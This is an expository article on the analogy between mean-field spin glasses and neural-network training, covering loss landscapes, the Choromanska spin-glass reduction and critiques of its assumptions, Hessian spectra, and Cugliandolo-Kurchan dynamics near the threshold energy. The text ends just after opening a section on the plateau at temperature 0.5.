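# Mean-field spin glasses and deep networks: where the analogy helps and where it fails

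## What is a mean-field spin glass, and why compare a neural network with one?

A spin glass is a disordered magnet. Its atomic magnets, or spins, act on one another with random strengths and signs, and at low temperature they freeze into an irregular arrangement instead of lining up. A mean-field spin glass is a simplified model in which every spin interacts with all the others, which lets physicists solve it exactly when the number of spins is very large. The comparison with neural networks starts from how they are trained. Training moves a great many adjustable numbers downhill on a complicated surface, from a random start and with some noise. Suddenly cooling a glass is a similar process, and for some mean-field glasses theory predicts in detail where the motion slows down and why.

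### Training a network

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, the weights. Training adjusts them on a set of examples with known answers. For each example a formula scores the gap between the network's output and the right answer, and the average score is the training loss:

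$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $w$ is the set of all the weights, $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's output on the $i$-th of $n$ inputs, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the score. A loss of zero means the network fits every example perfectly. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, a surface with one horizontal direction per weight and the loss as its height.

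Gradient descent computes the slope of this surface at the current weights and takes a small step in the steepest downward direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimate takes little computation but is noisy, so a single step may point slightly uphill even though the average step points down. The weights start at random values.

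Large networks often have far more weights than training examples. *No bad local minima* (Soudry and Carmon, 2016) gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training examples. A network is overparameterised if it can reach zero loss on its training data, and underparameterised if it cannot. Comparing the number of weights with the number of examples is therefore only a rule of thumb.

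A toy network with two weights and a single training example is already overparameterised. If its output is $w_1 w_2 x$ and the example has input 1 and answer 1, the squared-error loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, which is zero along the whole curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$.

### Cooling a glass

In physics the energy plays the part of the height. Each configuration of the spins has an energy, and a cold system moves towards lower values. Heat adds random kicks. Langevin dynamics puts the two together:

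$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \sigma_i} + \eta_i(t), \qquad \langle \eta_i(t)\,\eta_i(t')\rangle = 2T\,\delta(t-t')$$

The first term pushes spin $\sigma_i$ in the direction that lowers the energy $E$. The second, $\eta_i$, is random noise with zero mean. The formula on the right defines this noise as independent at different times, with a strength that grows with the temperature $T$. The dynamics reduce to gradient descent at zero temperature, while at infinite temperature the noise overwhelms the gradient and every configuration is equally likely.

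A quench is a sudden drop from high to low temperature. The system has no time to rearrange itself as it would during slow cooling, so it starts at low temperature in a random configuration. From there, it can move only toward lower energy, apart from small thermal fluctuations.

In a real spin glass, as Cugliandolo (2002), in *Dynamics of glassy systems*, describes, magnetic impurities sit at random places in a non-magnetic host. The interaction between two of them depends on their distance and changes sign quickly with it, so the interactions are effectively random too. The impurities stay put while their spins turn. Physicists call fixed randomness of this kind quenched disorder. (The shared word can mislead: a quench is an event, while quenched disorder is a set of parameters that never change during the motion.)

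Disorder causes frustration, which means that no arrangement of the spins satisfies every interaction. For example, suppose three spins can each point up or down, and their interactions favour A agreeing with B, B agreeing with C, and A opposing C. At most two of these can be satisfied at once. *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* (Castellani and Cavagna, 2005), a standard introduction, describes frustration as the main reason disordered systems have so many metastable states, which are configurations that trap the system even though others have lower energy.

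Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, match these ingredients with those of training:

| Training a network | Quenching a glass |
|---|---|
| Training loss | Energy |
| Weights | Spins |
| Dataset | Quenched disorder |
| Random initial weights | Configuration at infinite temperature |
| Noise from random batches | Thermal noise |
| Start of training | Quench |

The third row, perhaps the least obvious, pairs the dataset with the random interactions. The dataset determines the shape of the loss landscape, just as the interactions determine the shape of the energy landscape, and both stay fixed while the weights or spins change. The fourth row pairs the initial weights with a configuration at infinite temperature because the initial weights are independent of the data, just as the configuration is independent of the disorder.

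The match is looser in other places. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy. They also point out that SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the weights, so training may not settle into the equilibrium that a fixed temperature defines. Real photographs and their labels also have a great deal of structure, which independent random interactions lack.

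### The spherical 3-spin model

The earliest spin-glass model, by Edwards and Anderson, places spins on a lattice and lets only neighbours interact. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick then made the model mean-field by replacing the lattice with a fully connected graph, in which every pair of spins interacts (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026, *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions and Modern Artificial Neural Networks*). Each spin is then subject to the sum of a huge number of tiny influences, and the statistics of such sums become predictable as the system grows.

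The drawback of a mean-field model is that it has no spatial structure, since no spin is nearer to one spin than to another. In an ordinary material, a metastable state eventually decays because a droplet of the more stable arrangement can form and spread, which takes only a finite amount of energy. A mean-field model has no droplets or surfaces. Castellani and Cavagna note that the barriers around its metastable states can therefore become infinite as the number of spins grows, and a trapped system then stays trapped.

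The mean-field glass that researchers most often set beside neural networks is the spherical $p$-spin model, whose energy sums random products of $p$ spins at a time. For $p = 3$ the energy is

$$E = -\sum_{i<j<k} J_{ijk}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\,\sigma_k, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 = N$$

The sum runs over every group of three among the $N$ spins. Each coupling $J_{ijk}$ is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance $3/N^2$, drawn once and then held fixed. This fixed randomness is called quenched disorder. A system of 1,000 spins has about 166 million couplings.

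The spins here are continuous numbers instead of up-or-down choices, so the energy has a slope and gradient descent can be applied to them, as it can to a network's weights. The constraint on the right confines the configuration to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{N}$. Without this constraint the energy would have no lower bound, since multiplying every spin by 10 multiplies the energy by 1,000. (In the Langevin equation an extra term holds the spins on the sphere.) The variance of the couplings sets the scale of the energy. The energy is a sum of roughly $N^3/6$ terms, each with variance $3/N^2$, so at a random point of the sphere it has a variance of about $N/2$ and a typical size of order $\sqrt{N}$. A quench from infinite temperature therefore starts at an energy per spin near zero, far above the deep minima, whose total energies are of order $-N$.

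### Curvature, barriers and aging

The slope gives the downhill direction, but telling a valley floor from a mountain pass also requires the curvature. This is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss or energy. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Where the slope is zero, the point is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle, and the loss or energy still falls in some directions. An eigenvalue near zero marks a flat direction, along which the height barely changes.

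The two-weight network shows all of this. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ the loss is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of perfect solutions, where one weight grows as the other shrinks. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ the slope is also zero, but the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the point is a saddle.

The toy model also has a barrier. Its perfect solutions form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them must pass through a point where $w_1 w_2 = 0$, and there the loss is 1. In barrier crossing, noise carries a system over a higher region like this into another valley, typically a deeper one. This is slow, and the usual estimate is that the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature, so doubling the height squares the exponential factor.

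A system that moves slowly may be waiting to cross barriers, or it may be drifting where the slopes have almost vanished. A curve of the energy against time does not easily separate the two. Physicists therefore also measure how far the configuration itself travels. They let the system evolve for a waiting time $t_w$ after the quench, record the configuration, and compare it with the configuration a further time $t$ later. The mean-square displacement (MSD) is

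$$\Delta(t_w, t_w+t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\sigma_i(t_w) - \sigma_i(t_w+t)\big)^2$$

For a network, the weights replace the spins, and $N$ is the total number of weights. If four weights change by 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0, the MSD is 0.0275. On the sphere of the 3-spin model, the MSD rises to 2 when the later configuration no longer resembles the earlier one at all. If the MSD stops growing with $t$ for a while, the curve has a plateau, which means that the system is temporarily confined. Cugliandolo illustrates this with a particle in a structural glass that rattles inside a cage of its neighbours before it breaks out.

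In equilibrium, the mean-squared displacement (MSD) depends only on the elapsed time $t$, not on when the measurement starts. After a quench, the longer a glass has already evolved, the longer it takes to move a given distance. This slowdown is called aging. Until about 1990, the common view was that glassy systems simply froze. *Growing length scales in aging systems* (2010) describes how physicists then came to accept that these systems keep relaxing, but ever more slowly.

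Even an ordinary magnet, which is neither a glass nor disordered, can age. When it cools suddenly, patches of aligned spins form and grow. In the simplest case, their width increases as the square root of the time since the quench. In suitable units, a patch is 10 wide at time 100 and needs another 300 units to double. At time 10,000 it is 100 wide and needs another 30,000. The magnet therefore rearranges more slowly as it ages, although the patches need not cross any barrier that grows with the size of the magnet.

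### The puzzle, and two answers

A quenched 3-spin model stalls above its lowest energies, near the threshold energy, where the typical stationary points change from saddles to minima as the energy falls. To go lower, it would have to cross barriers, which takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of spins. A system with as many spins as a network has weights would in practice never cross them. If training is like a quench, it should also stall before reaching the lowest losses.

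A neural network can often fit every one of its training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights classified every training image correctly. The team then replaced all the labels with random ones, so that there was no rule to learn, and trained the network again with the same settings. It still fitted every training image, but its accuracy on new images fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. However, AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when the team added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

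Random labels make training a network more like the spin glass problem, because they put independent random numbers into the loss. Training still reaches the bottom of the loss landscape with these labels, so the structure in natural data cannot be the whole reason it gets there.

By 2018 researchers had proposed two kinds of answer. One was that the landscape is as rough as a glass's, but the roughness does little harm. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) started from the observation that large networks have many local minima yet perform about equally well from one training run to the next. Using a spin-glass model derived under strong assumptions, they argued that the low-lying minima of a large network lie in a band just above the global minimum, and that minima outside the band become exponentially rare as the network grows. They conjectured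 that SGD ends up in this band and that any minimum there is good enough. They considered it pointless to search for the global minimum, because it often overfits, matching the training examples closely but failing on new ones. Zecchina and Perrupato review a variant of this answer for simple networks with binary weights, in which typical solutions are isolated and hard to find, but rare, dense clusters of solutions attract many algorithms.

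The other answer is that there are no bad minima. Soudry and Carmon proved a result like this for networks with one hidden layer, a single output and a squared error. The slope is zero at a minimum, so each first-layer weight gives one linear equation for the errors on the training examples. If there are at least as many of these weights as examples, the equations generally have only one solution, in which every error is zero. The proof covers almost every dataset, but it relies on a particular noise term inside the network and on minima where the loss is smooth, and the guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, studied whether all the points below any given loss form one connected region. If they do, the weights can't get trapped above the lowest loss. They proved that networks with a single layer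 of rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs, approach this condition as they grow wider.

Extra weights can create a path around a barrier. With a second hidden unit, the toy network's output becomes $(a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2)x$. If $a_1 = b_1 = \cos\theta$ and $a_2 = b_2 = \sin\theta$, the loss is zero for every $\theta$, because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. Increasing $\theta$ from 0 to 180 degrees therefore moves the first pair of weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$ without raising the loss, so a barrier no longer separates the two branches.

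Soudry and Carmon objected that the spin-glass argument needs implausible assumptions, such as independence between the inputs and the correct answers, and becomes exact only for infinitely many weights. Their own theorem leaves out most of the networks that people use. A falling loss curve can't decide between the two accounts, because in both of them training descends without crossing barriers. They differ more over what happens afterwards. Weights in one of many separate pockets should stay confined, while weights on a connected floor can keep drifting with almost no increase in loss. However, the minima that Choromanska and colleagues describe also have many flat directions, which makes this contrast less sharp.

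## Can a network's loss be turned into a spin-glass energy?

The claim that a large network's minima cluster just above the global minimum rests on a derivation by Choromanska and colleagues. They started from an exact formula for a network's output and simplified it, one assumption at a time, until the loss had the form of a spherical $p$-spin energy. The algebra is short, but the assumptions are disputed, and at least one is false for any network of this kind with a hidden layer of more than one unit.

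### From paths to spins

The derivation concerns a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, with a single output used to sort inputs into two classes. The units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. The network's output is therefore a sum over all the paths from an input value to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by the weights along the way, or zero if any unit on the path outputs zero.

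Take one input with value 3 and two hidden units. The path through the first unit has weights 2 and 0.5, and the path through the second has weights −1 and 4. The first unit receives 6 and is on, so its path contributes 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. The second unit receives −3 and is off, so its path contributes nothing, and the output is 3. In general,

$$Y = q\sum_{i=1}^{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma} X_{ij}\,A_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{H} w_{ij}^{(k)}$$

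Here $n_0$ is the number of inputs, $\gamma$ is the number of paths that start at each input, $H$ is the number of layers of weights, and $q$ is a normalising constant. $X_{ij}$ is the value of input $i$, which is the same on all its paths, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if path $j$ from that input is active and 0 otherwise.

Everything so far is exact, but $A_{ij}$ poses a problem because it depends on both the input and the weights. Choromanska and colleagues replaced each $A_{ij}$ with a random variable that is 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise, with the same $\rho$ for every path, regardless of the input and the weights. Averaging over these variables turns every $A_{ij}$ into the constant $\rho$, which makes the output a polynomial in the weights. They then treated each $X_{ij}$ as an independent Gaussian random number, as if every path had its own input.

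The polynomial still lacks most of the terms of a spin-glass energy. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 88,500 weights and 7.84 million paths. Each path contributes a product of three weights, one from each layer. There are about $6.9 \times 10^{14}$ ordered products of three among 88,500 variables, so only about one in 88 million appears in the polynomial.

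Two further assumptions close this gap. The first, redundancy, is that the weights take only $\Lambda$ distinct values, where $\Lambda$ is the $H$-th root of the number of paths. The second, uniformity, is that these values are spread so evenly over the network that every ordered product of $H$ of them occurs once. In the example network $\Lambda$ is about 199, so the resulting glass has about 199 spins, one for each shared value, rather than one for each of the 88,500 weights.

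A spherical constraint then fixes the sum of the squares of the distinct weights. Last comes the loss itself, for which the team considered two formulas. The absolute loss is the distance $|Y_t - Y|$ between the label $Y_t$ and the output. They set the labels to plus or minus the largest value the output can reach, so that the output never overshoots and the loss is linear in $Y$. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - Y_t Y)$, is zero once the output is on the correct side by a margin. Here they replaced the maximum with another independent coin toss, which again leaves something linear. The sign of the label drops out, because a Gaussian coupling is as likely to be positive as negative. Apart from constants, the result in both cases is

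$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda} w_i^2 = 1$$

This is a spherical $p$-spin energy with $p = H$. A network with two hidden layers has three layers of weights, so it becomes the 3-spin model, up to the scale of the energy and a small share of terms in which a weight repeats.

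### Where the minima should lie

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had worked out how many stationary points such an energy has at each height, and Choromanska and colleagues applied the results to networks. The lowest energy is close to $-\Lambda E_0$, and the threshold energy is $-\Lambda E_\infty$, with $E_\infty = 2\sqrt{(H-1)/H}$. Above the threshold, almost every stationary point is a saddle with a great many downhill directions. Minima, and saddles with only a few downhill directions, lie in the band between the two levels. The lowest layer of this band contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one downhill direction, and so on upwards.

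For $p = 3$ the band is very thin. Chaudhari and Soatto (2015), in *On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks*, give $E_0$ as 1.657 and $E_\infty$ as 1.633. Both are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in the normalisation used earlier for the 3-spin model. A descent that stops at the threshold ends about 1.5% short of the lowest energy, which is why the minima in this picture are all nearly equally good.

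These statements hold in the limit of large $\Lambda$, and small networks are far from that limit. With $p = 3$, the formula for the mean number of minima grows as $e^{0.013\Lambda}$. For the example network, with $\Lambda$ near 199, this factor is only about 14, so "exponentially many minima" describes the network poorly.

To test the picture, Choromanska and colleagues ran descent from 1,000 random starting points on simulated spin glasses with 25 to 500 spins. They also trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. In both systems, the final values varied widely at small sizes and clustered together at large ones, and the spin-glass energies clustered around the threshold. Training ended at minima, or at saddles where only about 1% of the directions led downhill. The correlation between training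 loss and loss on new images fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500.

The resemblance is weak evidence for a spin glass. The team compared losses on new images, but the theory is about the training loss, and they rescaled the network losses with a fitted curve before comparing the spreads. Many large random systems fluctuate less as they grow, so a shrinking spread is not specific to spin glasses. The networks also had only one hidden layer, so $H = 2$, and the corresponding 2-spin energy is a quadratic function on a sphere. Such a function generally has only two minima, which are mirror images of each other, so it lacks the band of many minima where training could end.

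### The assumptions one by one

The inputs to different paths cannot all be independent, because many paths share the same input. In the example network, each of an image's 784 pixels feeds 10,000 paths, and the derivation replaces that pixel's single value with 10,000 independent random numbers.

The shortage is far worse if each weight counts as a spin, as in the usual side-by-side comparison of weights and spins. One of the networks in *Comparing Dynamics* has about 90,000 weights. The number of independent couplings in a 3-spin model of that size is

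$$\binom{90{,}000}{3} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}$$

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels, or about $4.7 \times 10^7$ pixel values, one for every 2.6 million couplings. The 60,000 labels hardly change the count. The coefficients of the network's loss are functions of this much smaller set of numbers, so they cannot all be independent. The 2014 derivation avoids this particular problem because it has only about 199 spins, but it assumes that 88,500 weights take 199 values.

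The coin tosses are also doubtful, since a ReLU's input determines whether it is on. If all units switch on with the same probability, each should be on for about the same fraction of the images. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) measured these fractions in a fully connected network and a convolutional one (a type designed for images), before and after training, with MNIST digits and with random inputs. The fractions varied widely from unit to unit in nearly every case, except in the untrained, fully connected network with random inputs. The coin tosses thus describe a network at the start of training better than one at the end. The fraction of units that each image switched on was mostly similar across images. Even equal fractions for all units would not have proved independence, and Baskerville and colleagues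 call this assumption the weakest link in the derivation.

Some evidence suggests that a network's weights are redundant. Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95% of a network's weights could be predicted from the rest, and when they let the weights of a small network take only three values, accuracy fell by less than 2.5%. These results concern how well a compressed network classifies, but the derivation also requires the simplified network's loss to have similar minima. Two functions can have nearly the same values everywhere and still have different minima if one of them has small ripples. The team's theorems do not rule out such ripples, because they bound the correlation between the outputs of the original and simplified networks.

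Baskerville and colleagues see little wrong with the spherical constraint, which resembles weight decay. Its fixed radius is more of a problem in residual networks, where extra connections let a signal skip layers. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, found that the overall scale of the weights in these networks determines whether short or long paths dominate the loss, and that this scale grows during training.

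The derivation's omissions may matter as much as its assumptions. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the final formula does not contain the labels, so the loss is the same whatever the network has to learn. The formula also omits the nonlinearity of the units and the hinge loss's floor at zero. The hinge loss is exactly zero wherever the network classifies every example with enough margin, which can hold throughout a region of weight space. No such region exists after the derivation replaces the maximum in the hinge loss with a coin toss.

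### Attempts at repair

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, who originated the connection, acknowledged these weaknesses in *Open Problem* (2015). They wrote that it relies on "possibly unrealistic assumptions" and asked whether anyone could drop some of them.

Kawaguchi dropped five of the seven assumptions behind the spin-glass reduction and weakened the other two. He kept the averaging over path activations but used a squared loss, the real inputs and the real labels. The loss then reduces to that of a deep linear network, whose units apply no nonlinearity. He proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum, although networks with two or more hidden layers have some saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. This result is awkward for the spin-glass picture because it shows that random path activations alone do not produce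 a rough landscape. The roughness has to come from the assumptions Kawaguchi discarded, above all the independent random couplings. His model is no closer to practice in one respect, because a linear network can't represent most of what a ReLU network can.

Littwin and Wolf extended the derivation to residual networks, whose paths have different lengths, and obtained a sum of $p$-spin energies with different values of $p$. With a common choice of initial weights, and if half the units are on, the dominant path length is a third of the network's depth. They did not need to assume that the couplings were independent for this part of the analysis, but had to assume it again to count stationary points. They also state that the original assumptions "do not hold".

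Chaudhari and Soatto allowed paths to depend on one another and showed that this dependence contributes little if the network is sparse, with few nonzero weights per unit. But they assumed that the weights are independent random numbers, and there is no reason to expect them to remain so during training. Their spins are again a limited set of values that the weights can take.

Baskerville and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a general activation function, the rule by which a unit turns its input into its output. This adds a non-random term to the spin-glass energy but leaves the exponential growth rate of the number of stationary points unchanged. They argue that this strengthens the 2014 derivation by showing that it does not depend on ReLUs. But they also see it as a limitation, because the choice of activation function can make a large difference to training in practice, and a theory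 that does not capture this difference can explain only part of how real networks behave.

The conclusion that bad minima are rare may not require a spin glass. Soudry and Hoffer, in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, approached it directly for networks with one hidden layer and a squared loss by bounding the volume of the regions of weight space that contain bad minima. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, builds a spin glass from a trained network, but with the units as spins and the weights as couplings. Its energy therefore describes patterns of activity, not the shape of the loss.

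### Comparing the curvatures

A spin-glass energy also implies a specific pattern of curvature, which researchers can check without testing the assumptions. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) explains that the eigenvalues of the Hessian in the $p$-spin model form a semicircle whose centre moves with the energy. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compares this shape with the spectra of two large image classifiers at the end of training. Citing this and similar studies, Baskerville and colleagues describe the real spectra as far from a semicircle, with several large outliers and a great many eigenvalues at zero.

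At a finer scale, the agreement is very good. *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues follow random-matrix statistics for several architectures and datasets. This doesn't support the spin-glass analogy, because the same statistics appear in logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is convex and so has no bad minima. The paper recommends assuming random-matrix statistics for the gaps but not for the spectrum as a whole.

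### Two claims

Huang and Deng write in their 2026 review of the field that the assumptions of variable independence and redundancy "remain unverified for practical architectures". For the inputs, the independence assumption is actually false, since one pixel feeds many paths.

The mathematical claim that a network's loss is a $p$-spin energy fails for real networks because its derivation does not hold for them. A weaker claim is still tenable, that the two landscapes share some properties, such as good minima that descent can reach without crossing barriers. Very different functions can share these properties.

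Observing training can test only the weaker claim. A training run yields a loss curve and a record of how far the weights have moved. Many landscapes could produce the same two curves, so a match with a spin glass's curves would not make the derivation valid. Comparing dynamics does have one advantage over counting minima, because it concerns the part of the landscape that descent actually reaches. Baskerville and colleagues note that even a perfect match in the statistics of stationary points might be irrelevant to gradient descent, which runs for far less than exponential time and visits very little of the landscape.

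## What does a mean-field glass do after a quench?

A quenched 3-spin model stalls slightly above its lowest energies. Cugliandolo and Kurchan (1993), in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, solved its dynamics for an infinitely large system. Their solution gives the energy at which the system stalls and explains the slowdown by the curvature of the energy landscape, without barrier crossing. For about 25 years, researchers used this solution as the general picture of how mean-field glasses behave. Later work confirmed it for the 3-spin model but found that glasses with a slightly more general energy function can behave differently.

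### Two functions in place of all the spins

Each of the $N$ spins follows its own equation of motion, with its own random couplings. In a very large system, however, averages over all the spins come out the same for almost every draw of the couplings, and two such averages are enough to describe the motion. The correlation function $C$ compares the configuration at time $t$ with the one at an earlier time $t'$. The response function $R$ gives the average shift of a spin at time $t$ per unit of a small extra force $h$ that acted on it at time $t'$:

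$$C(t,t')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle\sigma_i(t)\,\sigma_i(t')\rangle, \qquad R(t,t')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\langle\sigma_i(t)\rangle}{\partial h_i(t')}$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the thermal noise. On the sphere $C(t,t)=1$, so the MSD is $2(1-C)$. The correlation is 1 if the system has not moved and 0 if the two configurations are unrelated.

The Cugliandolo-Kurchan equations describe how both functions evolve. For a 3-spin model that starts from a random configuration, and in the notation of Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, they are, for $t>t'$,

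$$\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t}=-\mu(t)\,C(t,t')+3\int_0^t C(t,s)\,R(t,s)\,C(s,t')\,ds+\frac{3}{2}\int_0^{t'}C(t,s)^2\,R(t',s)\,ds$$

$$\frac{\partial R(t,t')}{\partial t}=-\mu(t)\,R(t,t')+3\int_{t'}^{t}C(t,s)\,R(t,s)\,R(s,t')\,ds$$

The term with $\mu(t)$ keeps the spins on the sphere by pulling every spin towards zero with the strength needed to hold $C(t,t)$ at 1. By itself, it would make the system's correlation with its earlier states decay exponentially.

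The integrals with the factor 3 describe feedback. At an earlier time $s$, each spin pushed on the spins it interacts with and shifted them slightly, and that shift now changes the force on the original spin. This feedback matters only if the effect of the earlier push persists, which the factor $R(t,s)$ measures, and if the configuration still resembles the one at time $s$, which the factor $C(t,s)$ measures.

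The last integral in the equation for $C$ comes from the random couplings. Because these never change, the force on a spin at time $t$ resembles the force at time $s$ as long as the two configurations are similar. The factor $\tfrac{3}{2}C^2$ measures that resemblance. Quenched disorder therefore acts on a single spin like extra noise with a long memory, added to the memoryless thermal noise. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, find the same two ingredients, which they call a random force and a retarded friction, when they follow a single weight of a perceptron (a one-layer network) during gradient descent.

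The two functions also determine the energy. From here on, $E$ stands for the energy per spin:

$$E(t)=-\frac{3}{2}\int_0^t C(t,s)^2\,R(t,s)\,ds, \qquad \mu(t)=T-3E(t)$$

Just after the quench, $C$ and $R$ are both close to 1, so the energy falls as $-1.5\,t$. The energy cannot keep falling at that rate for long, since its lowest possible value is about −1.17.

Physicists first derived these equations by non-rigorous methods. Ben Arous, Dembo and Guionnet (2006), in *Cugliandolo-Kurchan equations for dynamics of Spin-Glasses*, proved that over any fixed time interval, the correlation and the accumulated response in a single system converge to the solution of the equations as $N$ grows. Their proof replaces the exact sphere with a steep penalty that keeps the spins near it. Sellke (2023), in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, extended the result to the exact sphere.

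### Where the energy stops falling

The energy at which the system stalls follows from the Hessian. On the sphere, the Hessian combines the second derivatives of the energy along the sphere's tangent directions with a term from the energy's radial slope, which enters because a path along the sphere bends inwards. Every term of the energy is a product of $p$ spins, so stretching the configuration by 1% changes the energy by about $p$%. This fixes the radial slope, which shifts all the eigenvalues by $-pE$.

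The other contribution is the ordinary matrix of second derivatives. Its entries are sums of random couplings, and they behave like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $p(p-1)/2N$. For a large symmetric matrix of this kind the eigenvalues fill a semicircle around zero, whose half-width is twice the square root of $N$ times the variance. Together, the two contributions give a semicircle centred on $-pE$ that extends over

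$$-pE-\sqrt{2p(p-1)}\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;-pE+\sqrt{2p(p-1)}$$

For $p=3$ the half-width is $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.46$. As the energy falls, the semicircle keeps its shape and slides to the right:

| Energy per spin | Centre | Lower edge | Share of directions that curve downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.46 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.96 | 23% |
| −1.0 | 3.0 | −0.46 | 2.9% |
| −1.1 | 3.3 | −0.16 | 0.6% |
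| −1.155 | 3.46 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.172 | 3.52 | 0.05 | 0 |

The lower edge reaches zero at

$$E_{\text{th}}=-\sqrt{\frac{2(p-1)}{p}}$$

which for $p=3$ is about −1.155. This is the threshold energy, where typical stationary points change from saddles to minima. Exactly at the threshold the minima are marginal, which means that their smallest curvatures are arbitrarily close to zero, so they have a great many nearly flat directions.

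The last row of the table shows the ground state. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (Folena and Zamponi, 2023) gives a formula for how fast the number of minima at a given energy grows with $N$. For the 3-spin model, the growth rate falls to zero at an energy of −1.172, and there are no minima below that.

Bonnaire and colleagues show why the bulk of the spectrum should follow a semicircle even at the special points that descent heads for, not just at typical ones. The probability that the spectrum of such a random matrix departs visibly from a semicircle shrinks like $e^{-cN^2}$, with $c$ a positive constant. The number of distinguishably different configurations on the sphere grows only like $e^{cN}$, so at large $N$ there are far too few to expect an exception among them. A few stray eigenvalues can still leave the semicircle.

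### Slowing down without barriers

Descent is fast when many directions lead down. At an energy of −1, only about 3 in every 100 directions still curve downwards, and at −1.1 only 6 in 1,000. The system can still go down, but finding a way takes longer and longer because the surface curves up along nearly all directions.

Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAMITE*, turn this into an estimate of the speed. Suppose the energy is a small amount $\epsilon$ above the threshold. The lower edge of the semicircle then lies below zero by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, and the area of the sliver that sticks out is proportional to $\epsilon^{3/2}$. If the time needed to descend further is inversely proportional to this share of downward directions, it grows as $\epsilon^{-3/2}$, and therefore

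$$E(t)-E_{\text{th}}\;\propto\;t^{-2/3}$$

The system's distance from the threshold shrinks with time as a power law with an exponent of about −2/3, so it needs about 32 times as long to come ten times closer. In a numerical solution of the 3-spin equations after a quench to zero temperature, the exponent converges to this value.

The argument is only heuristic. It does not use the value of $p$, so it should also apply to the quadratic 2-spin model. But Bonnaire and colleagues solve that case exactly and find that the energy approaches its limit as $1/t$, which is faster than the argument predicts. For $p=3$, the numerical result is therefore stronger evidence than the argument.

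With 1,000 spins, the landscape of the 2-spin model has 2,000 stationary points: two minima, two maxima and 1,996 saddles. There is no valley to get trapped in, and in a large system the energy does approach its lowest value. But the energy falls slowly, as a power law, and the model ages, as Ben Arous and colleagues note. Slow relaxation and aging are therefore not evidence of a rough landscape with many minima, since they can occur whenever the number of downward directions shrinks gradually.

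The 3-spin model has exponentially many minima, and descent stalls among the highest of them. *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020) points out that any cooling schedule, from sudden to arbitrarily slow, ends at the same threshold energy, although slow cooling improves the result for many optimisation problems.

### The plateau at a temperature of 0.5

At zero temperature the system only moves downhill in energy, but at a positive temperature noise also shakes it. The mean-squared displacement (MSD) then combines fast fluctuations with a slow drift, and its curve has a plateau if the fluctuations reach their full size before the drift becomes noticeable.

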